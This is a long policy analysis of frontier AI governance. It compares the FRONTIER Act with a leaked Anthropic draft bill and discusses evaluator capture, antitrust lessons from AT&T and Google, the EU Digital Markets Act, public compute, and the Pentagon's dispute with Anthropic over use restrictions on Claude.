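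A compliance auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a useless plan, but the verification organisation has to judge whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It must also judge this for models the company uses only internally.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act compared

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in outline, but several clauses would give officials far less power over developers.

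| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves outside evaluators? | A Commerce Department official licenses them | They register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What must a court weigh? | Whether a final order is arbitrary or unlawful | Every question afresh, and the harm from blocking |
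| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces state rules on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, and states also cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Who can update the standards? | The Commerce Department, after public comment | Congress |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license verification organisations after finding them independent of the AI industry. The official would have to revoke a licence if an organisation lost that independence or approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to be licensed. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could pay their evaluators under the draft as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

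That condition does not cover the payment an evaluator cares about most, next year's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem but does not remove it, because each developer would still choose its evaluator from among the licensed organisations.

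The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger is too urgent to give one. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, with a new written finding each time.

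Except on constitutional grounds, a court could review a provisional order only if the secretary followed it with a final one. A secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in about $8 billion in that time. The threat of such an order could be enough to persuade a company to do what an administration wants on an unrelated matter. The bill does give the company a hearing within the Commerce Department, and it forbids a second provisional order on the same facts.

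Anthropic's draft would prevent this abuse, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act. But this would delay the response when the danger is real. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but a judge may need longer to understand a technical dispute about a model. A law could avoid much of this trade-off by letting an official act at once and having the order expire within a few days unless a judge extends it, but neither text does this.

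In Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would still hear about that harm, since the department would have to prove the risk, but could conclude from a statute that lists only the harms of blocking that Congress worries more about wrongly blocking a model than about wrongly leaving one available.

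The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a court overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, American judges usually leave technical judgements to officials.

Preemption occurs when a national law displaces state or local laws on the same matter. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft. Both texts exempt state laws that protect children. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the Act's rules.

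One national rule would lower developers' compliance costs, but it would also leave a single department for companies to lobby or a president to control. Anthropic's draft makes this risk more serious because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define an acceptable level of safety. States could not do either, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress.

Anthropic's draft is stricter in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. It covers models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and its revenue test is $500 million. It seems to require companies well below the FRONTIER Act's top tier to undergo outside evaluations every 180 days. The draft would therefore give Anthropic weaker evaluators while subjecting some of its smaller rivals to evaluations that the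 FRONTIER Act would not require.

### The companies' defence

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see how the company's published proposals would look as a bill. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the draft a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" that left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He also said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei later said he had not read the draft and that his team had exceeded its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes).

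Lawmakers need help from people who understand frontier models, and they commonly ask developers for draft wording. But a draft gives its author an advantage even if nobody adopts it whole, because others then negotiate over its clauses. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes this objection to Anthropic's text. He thinks that by offering it as a starting point, Anthropic showed that it would accept a much weaker law.

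Anthropic also had reason to fear the executive branch. It was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department had restricted its models in June. Hashim, who dislikes the bill, describes the bill as the work of a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

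This explains the court clause well, and under the government test the public has a reason to want that clause too. It only partly explains the evaluator clause. A hostile official could use licensing to exclude an evaluator that refused to condemn an unpopular company. But Congress could have the licences issued by a board that the president can't easily dismiss, while Anthropic's draft removes licensing altogether. By Carpenter's standard, the draft moved away from a plausible version of the public interest and towards the company's. It is evidence of an attempt to influence the rules, but the attempt has so far gone badly and no law has yet followed from it.

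### Can developers agree to limit themselves?

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

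$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words in a test text, treating each word as one prediction, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one quarter, its perplexity falls to 4. Since lower perplexity means greater ability, a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

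Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected the limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the model could stay within the limit while growing more dangerous.

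An agreement among competitors to hold back their products also looks like a cartel. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive doesn't automatically excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. A technical safety standard may be easier to defend than a ban on bidding, but companies can misuse joint work on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

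A limit on AI could weaken or strengthen the leading developers. If it also covered models that companies use internally, followers could catch up while the leaders waited, and nobody could have exclusive access to a model for long. But if the leaders judged whether each company's safeguards were adequate, they could approve their own and hold back a newcomer.

Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law and put it under a regulator's supervision. It did this for the railways in 1948, when it overrode President Truman's veto and let them set prices together, subject to approval by the Interstate Commerce Commission. That arrangement protected the railways from competition for decades. An AI exemption would be safer if it covered only specified safety limits, expired on a fixed date and left the decisions to people who don't work for the developers.

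### Private regulators with public licences

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposes another way to use the industry's expertise. A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers. If an organisation ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence.

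Part of Ball's case is that a private body can rewrite a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It can also pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and several bodies could try different methods at the same time. Officials would have less direct control over developers, which would help limit the concentration of power in government.

The plan's weakness is that developers choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. A bank could take its business to a more generous agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Bullock raises the same objection to self-certified AI evaluators. The lawsuit protection adds to the problem, because a person harmed by a misused model might have nobody to sue except a criminal without money.

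The FRONTIER Act uses part of this idea. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports it because it licenses verifiers to judge safety plans instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete on their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and doesn't protect them from lawsuits in return. It does protect the verifiers, whom victims could sue only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore have little to fear except losing its licence.

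### What makes capture harder

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

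Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. Audits of AI models would also be harder to check, because two competent experts may disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas a second engineer can measure a factory's smoke again.

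The same method could still improve the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would pay a fee set by law into a common fund, and the government would assign each of them a licensed verifier by lottery. The companies would still pay for verification but could not reward a lenient verifier with another contract. A lottery would also prevent officials from sending a hostile verifier to a company they disliked. Officials would still decide which organisations enter the lottery, so the licensing body would need some independence from the president.

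Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for auditors, AI research and policy work. A university group that depends on a developer for money or access to models may hesitate to criticise it. The researchers also want more technical expertise in government, which would make officials less dependent on a company's account of its own product.

Public drafting helps more modestly. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the June bill. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it, and within days the company promised to change it. Open comment doesn't give everyone equal influence, though. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) found that businesses submitted more than half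 of the comments on a sample of US federal rules, and that agencies tended to shift the rules towards what businesses asked for.

Companies can also hide problems that no outsider knows to ask about. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee may know of a violation long before it causes an incident.

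State laws give the public a second chance when Congress or a federal agency fails. State legislation also shaped the FRONTIER Act, whose outside audits expand on an Illinois bill, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If Congress had blocked state action a year earlier, there might have been no Illinois bill to copy. A preemption clause that expired after three years, as in the June draft, would preserve some pressure on companies, because they would have to keep persuading Congress that the federal rules were working.

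An agency also needs the power to revise its rules as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review the requirements for safety plans every year. The official may also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which frees companies from the law, but may not lower them. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring the company under the Act.

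## Can competition law and access rules spread control of AI?

Competition law and access rules are meant to disperse market power, whereas safety laws affect competition only as a side effect. Authorities can block a merger, split a company, or make a dominant company share something its rivals need. The US government tried most of these remedies on AT&T between 1913 and 1984. The results suggest that newcomers need a way to reach customers as well as access to technology. Most such rules for AI were unfinished or under appeal in December 2026.

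### How the rules work

| Rule | What it could do in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Stop a cloud company from buying a model developer | Misses growth without mergers, and many partnerships |
| Break-up | Split one developer into two competitors | Expensive, and later mergers can undo it |
| Separation of layers | Make a company choose between renting out compute and training models | Each part can still dominate its own layer |
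| Duty to deal fairly | Make a developer sell its model to every application maker on similar terms | Somebody has to decide what is fair |
| Interoperability | Let a rival's assistant use the calendar and email on a phone | More companies handle private data |
| Public compute | Give universities and start-ups time on state-funded chips | Officials decide who gets it |

Merger control is easiest to apply to direct rivals, because their merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is harder when the companies work in different layers. Suppose a company that makes 80 per cent of AI chips buys the most popular site for sharing models. Neither market's index changes, so the authority has to predict whether the new owner will make the site work best with its own chips.

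*AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a duty to deal fairly, based on the net neutrality rules that the legal scholar Tim Wu suggested for broadband companies in 2003. OpenAI sells its models to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT, so it has a motive to give them worse terms than its own product gets, and the proposed duty would forbid it from doing so.

Regulators would need judgement to apply such a rule. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding company, had to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Under the rule, a regulator would have had to decide whether a developer must supply a company that its main rival is about to buy. The rule would also have to let developers cut off dangerous customers, and a developer could use that exception against a competitor.

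### The telephone monopoly

In 1907 independent companies ran about half of America's telephones. AT&T was buying up some of them and refusing to connect many of the others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, facing an antitrust case, it promised to let independents connect, to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and to stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval.

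The promise helped the remaining independents survive, but it did little to make them compete with AT&T. In 1921 Congress exempted approved telephone mergers from antitrust law, and AT&T went back to buying companies. Regulators supervised its prices and left it a monopoly in most places. By 1956 it controlled 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which used technology from Bell Labs, its research arm.

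The Justice Department sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. The Defense Department objected. Bell Labs had developed radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1953 a new administration took office, and its attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The defence secretary then backed the company, writing that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in 1956 with a settlement close to what AT&T had proposed.

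AT&T remained one company but had to license its existing patents for free and future ones at reasonable rates. The 7,820 existing patents made up 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. AT&T also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

### What free patents did

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other companies built on Bell's patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so the researchers counted other companies' citations to Bell patents. To estimate what would have happened without the settlement, they matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners. Matched patents were from the same year and technology class, and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949.

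The two groups received similar numbers of citations each year until 1954. The Bell patents then received more from 1955, when the outline of the settlement was already known, until around 1960, when the average Bell patent expired. A Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the settlement.

Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more often, and larger and older companies about 6 per cent more. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other companies that already had the right to use the patents did not cite them more often. This makes it less likely that citations rose because Bell's technology had become more useful at the time.

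Nearly all the increase came from outside the telephone industry. It was large in measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. In telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, the researchers found no increase. A start-up could now use Bell's designs to make a better telephone, but the Bell companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

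Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The researchers' estimate of $5.7 billion for the value of the extra patents is an upper limit, since it assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the free licences. But the contrast between industries is convincing, because the same settlement freed all the patents on the same day.

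Like a free patent, an open-weight model gives newcomers technology but not customers. Sharing technology would probably achieve less in AI than it did in 1956. About 58 per cent of Bell's patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell did not operate, and the settlement barred it from entering them. A start-up that used the transistor to make hearing aids never had to compete with AT&T. OpenAI and Google can enter almost any software market, so a start-up using their technology has no such protection.

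Bell also had little reason to cut its research after losing its patent income, because regulators let it earn a set return on its investment. An AI developer that had to give away its models might spend less on developing new ones.

### The break-up of 1984

The government sued again in 1974, with similar complaints about telephone equipment, and the Defense Department objected again. This time AT&T agreed to a break-up, which took effect in January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, while its local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies that no longer had a reason to prefer Western Electric's equipment.

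*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patents by US inventors rose by 19 per cent and became more diverse after Bell was broken up. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's successors patented less than before, but produced as many top inventions. This result counts against a common argument for keeping large AI companies whole, that only a giant can afford the best research, though a telephone network is very different from a frontier model.

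In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the economists who carried out the study still warn that splitting a company can be enormously expensive and that there is little evidence about the effects. Mergers later put most of the seven regional companies created by AT&T's break-up inside two, Verizon and a new AT&T, so a break-up needs merger control to preserve it.

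### AI partnerships and mergers

Cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers without buying them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand internal documents in a study of three such partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. An FTC staff report from January 2025 found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted on or to control certain decisions. It also found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

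The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider, and for other developers to get chips and engineers. The investors could also learn confidential details about a competitor's models. But the report was a study and changed none of the contracts. Microsoft's exclusive hold on OpenAI weakened later because the two companies renegotiated their terms. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review their partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

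An ordinary purchase can also escape review if the target is small. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that a merger normally needs EU approval only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million, which is below that threshold. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that revenue, so the figure clearly understates the site's importance. Germany avoids this problem by also reviewing deals worth more than €400 million if the target does substantial business there.

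Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to users of every company's chips. The US Justice Department was inquiring into the deal in October, and ten civil society groups had asked European authorities to investigate. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold. An EU court was due to rule on the challenge in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the EU may have less power to review purchases of small AI companies.

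### What the Google rulings changed

A federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also proposed making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that idea in March 2025.

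In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, largely because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. His remedy covers AI products as well as search. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini assistant, and agreements that make Gemini or Google Search the default can last only a year. Google must also give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use Google Search. These competitors can include AI companies that offer search.

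The AI terms are useful because they apply before Gemini has a monopoly. If a phone maker finds a better assistant, it can change the default within a year. But Google may still pay to be the default, and few start-ups could outbid it. The shared data may mostly help OpenAI, which already serves around a billion people. That would weaken Google without giving many more people control of AI.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the verdict overturned, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Federal enforcers object to Google continuing to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, and the states want to ban Google from paying for default positions on phones, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. The appeal court could hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

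In a separate advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law but refused to break up the company. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the tools it had used illegally. He works for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that filed briefs supporting the government. AT&T's history partly supports his view, since the telephone equipment market opened up only after the local telephone companies and Western Electric had different owners.

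### Europe's Digital Markets Act

American competition law mostly punishes a company after a court has found an offence. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that breaches these duties can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

AI models are not among the services the DMA covers, but *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* argues that the act still affects AI by regulating the products around the models. The owner of a phone's operating system must let users uninstall its AI agent unless the agent is essential. It must also give rival agents the same access to the phone's hardware and software as its own agent has. If the EU designates the owner's agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the owner must show users a screen where they can choose between agents.

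On 16 July 2026 the European Commission defined this access for Android by listing 11 features that Google must open to rival AI services. Google has appealed against this decision and another that requires it to share search data. It says the first weakens Android's security and the second exposes people's search histories, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

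Google has a commercial reason to say so, but the privacy risk exists. An assistant that rearranges a meeting may have to read emails, check a calendar and send a reply. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) recommends that regulators test each security objection and examine the safeguards on the gatekeeper's own assistant just as closely.

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply. One reason, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, is that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave. The same document states that their large investments in AI reinforce their position. They will have to make it easier for customers to move data and change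 software. They also must not use the commercial data that their business customers generate, according to OMI Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*.

The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft complains that Google's cloud business was not designated.

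The cloud rules reduce the power of technology companies to a limited extent. A hospital will find it easier to leave Azure, but there will be no more chips, and the same few companies will still own most of them. The rules also give officials more discretion. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fell short of the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the Commission designated them on its own assessment of the market. The companies can appeal, which makes this power much safer than an informal demand from a minister.

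### Who would control personal AI agents?

A personal AI agent acts for its user, for example by booking a holiday or choosing a health insurance plan. All the major AI companies have released one for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) argues that a few such agents could concentrate both market and political power.

Colville (2026) summarises the report's reasoning in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. If people do most of their shopping, reading and messaging through one agent, its owner can charge shops for access to these users, favour partners who pay, and influence which political news users see. The agent may also handle people's dealings with essential services, so its owner, or a government with influence over the owner, could threaten to cut people off from those services.

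Google and Microsoft begin with a large advantage. Colville counts 29 Google products, from Gmail to Maps, that Google's assistant draws on, and 18 Microsoft products that Microsoft's assistant draws on. A start-up's agent might reason just as well, but it needs access to the user's calendar to be as useful. Telephone manufacturers were in a similar position when the Bell System refused to connect their phones.

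The Open Markets Institute has suggested a rule like those for telephone networks, under which a platform that admits some AI agents would have to admit all of them on equal terms. Amazon has sued over Comet, an AI browser from the start-up Perplexity that can shop for its user, arguing that it endangers customers' data. Under the institute's proposal, a neutral body would set security standards for agents, so that a platform could reject an unsafe agent but could not use security as an excuse to exclude a competitor.

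The danger is plausible but still mostly a forecast. At least six companies offer these agents, and most people have had little time to become attached to one. Existing power also doesn't guarantee success, since Apple controls the iPhone and has struggled for years to improve Siri. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the structure of the AI market unsettled. In one of his four scenarios, models become cheap and interchangeable, so they stop being a chokepoint. In another, models are interchangeable but so expensive to produce that only giant companies can supply them. Equal access for agents would be useful in both because it would let users switch, but in the second it wouldn't change who owns the data centres.

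This is a reason to set interoperability rules early. They cost less while companies are still designing their agents, and officials do not have to guess which company would otherwise win. A useful rule would also let people transfer their agent's memory of their preferences to a competitor's agent, so that they would not have to start again when they switch.

### Public compute

Governments can also provide computing capacity themselves. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers compute and access to models, much of it contributed by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the cluster cannot operate unless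 the legislature funds it.

These programmes are far too small to create new frontier developers. Isambard-AI has about 0.3 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The EU has planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if all five are built and each chip equals an Nvidia H100, they would have less than a third of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025.

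Programmes that give researchers computing time could help outsiders check what companies claim. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that academic freedom means little if scientists cannot afford to test the most powerful systems. Universities that depend on free credits from cloud companies may also choose research that suits those companies. A publicly owned cluster reduces that dependence more than a programme built on company donations, but independent scientists need to decide who gets time on it so that a minister cannot exclude a critic.

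A subsidy for renting private compute is less likely to disperse power. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to such subsidies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market in which two competing companies adapt one provider's foundation model for their own products. In this model, compute subsidies benefit consumers only if the costs of compute and data preparation are already low. Rules that push down the two companies' prices benefit consumers only when those costs are high, because lower prices also give the companies less reason to improve their products. In some cases a subsidy leaves consumers better off but also raises the profits of the provider, the most powerful company in the model.

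### A new expert agency

American authorities have mostly applied old laws to these problems. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart (2026) call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the hasty fixes that make software harder to maintain. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers leave out the cloud services, search engines and app stores through which AI reaches people.

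Ramzanali and Lenhart contrast the agency with a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised that idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that the stockbrokers' body works only because a federal agency oversees it and Congress has passed laws for it to enforce. By the company test, their proposal is clearly stronger, since the developers would not be supervising themselves.

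A permanent agency could also replace some of the bargaining between companies and the White House. For example, the government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after informal negotiations. An agency that had to publish its reasons and defend them in court would be easier for the public to check.

But it would also put safety, competition and data under one authority. A president who controlled its leaders could threaten a company with a safety investigation and a competition case at once. Congress can no longer rely on fixed terms to protect those leaders, now that the FTC has lost much of its independence. Leaving competition cases with separate enforcers, including the states, would limit the damage if the agency fell under political control.

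### Would more competitors race harder?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. More developers would also be harder to supervise, particularly for an office as small as the EU's model evaluation unit.

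This is a serious objection to splitting a frontier developer in two or subsidising new ones, but a much weaker objection to most of the rules above. A rival assistant that gains access to an Android calendar can run on an existing model. Portable cloud data doesn't help anyone train a frontier model sooner, and separating Google's cloud business from its laboratory wouldn't change the number of laboratories. Regulators worried about a race could therefore concentrate on access for applications and customers, while applying the same safety rules to every frontier developer.

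### Can remedies arrive in time?

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the case was still on appeal more than six years later. The government's campaign to separate AT&T's local companies from Western Electric took 35 years. The economist Scherer (2005) concluded that courts can understand complicated technology but have typically taken far too long, and that secure monopolies tended to delay innovation in the meantime. He suggested that judges make more use of court-appointed experts.

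Rules set in advance are faster. The EU took just under 13 months to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the companies have until June 2027 to comply. Even that might be too slow if AI sharply accelerates AI research. Competition law is therefore a poor defence against the sudden takeover that Forethought describes, though it may still prevent the dependence on a few companies that would make such a takeover easier.

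### Leverage over companies

Competition cases give officials leverage over companies. White House recordings show that in 1971 Richard Nixon discussed using the threat of antitrust suits to influence television networks' coverage. He also ordered an official to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which requires the Justice Department to publish its antitrust settlements and a judge to decide whether they serve the public interest. AT&T's 1956 settlement, which its managers had helped to design in private, was not subject to such a review. But the judge who reviewed the 1982 agreement to break up the company insisted on changes before approving it.

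The Tunney Act does not prevent political pressure. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired two senior antitrust officials after a dispute over its settlement of a lawsuit about the merger of two technology companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks. One of the officials, Roger Alford, later said that politically connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement. American states and injured companies can also bring antitrust cases themselves, a safeguard that depends less on the department. The states in the Google search case have their own appeal, so a private agreement between Google and the White House would not end the case.

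The 1956 settlement also shows that officials may protect a monopoly they find useful. The Defense Department wanted Bell Labs left intact because it depended on the company's research. A government that relied on one AI developer for its weapons or intelligence would have a similar reason to oppose a break-up. That is an argument for dispersing market power before such dependence develops.

Even successful competition policy would barely affect the government's own use of AI. If five companies sell equally good models, one that refuses to help with mass surveillance can slow an agency down, but the agency needs only one of the other four to agree.

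## Can law restrain a government that wants unrestricted use of AI?

When Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for two purposes, the department turned to other suppliers. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration also tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts, and won in one and lost in the other. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for either purpose.

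### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

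That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers security.

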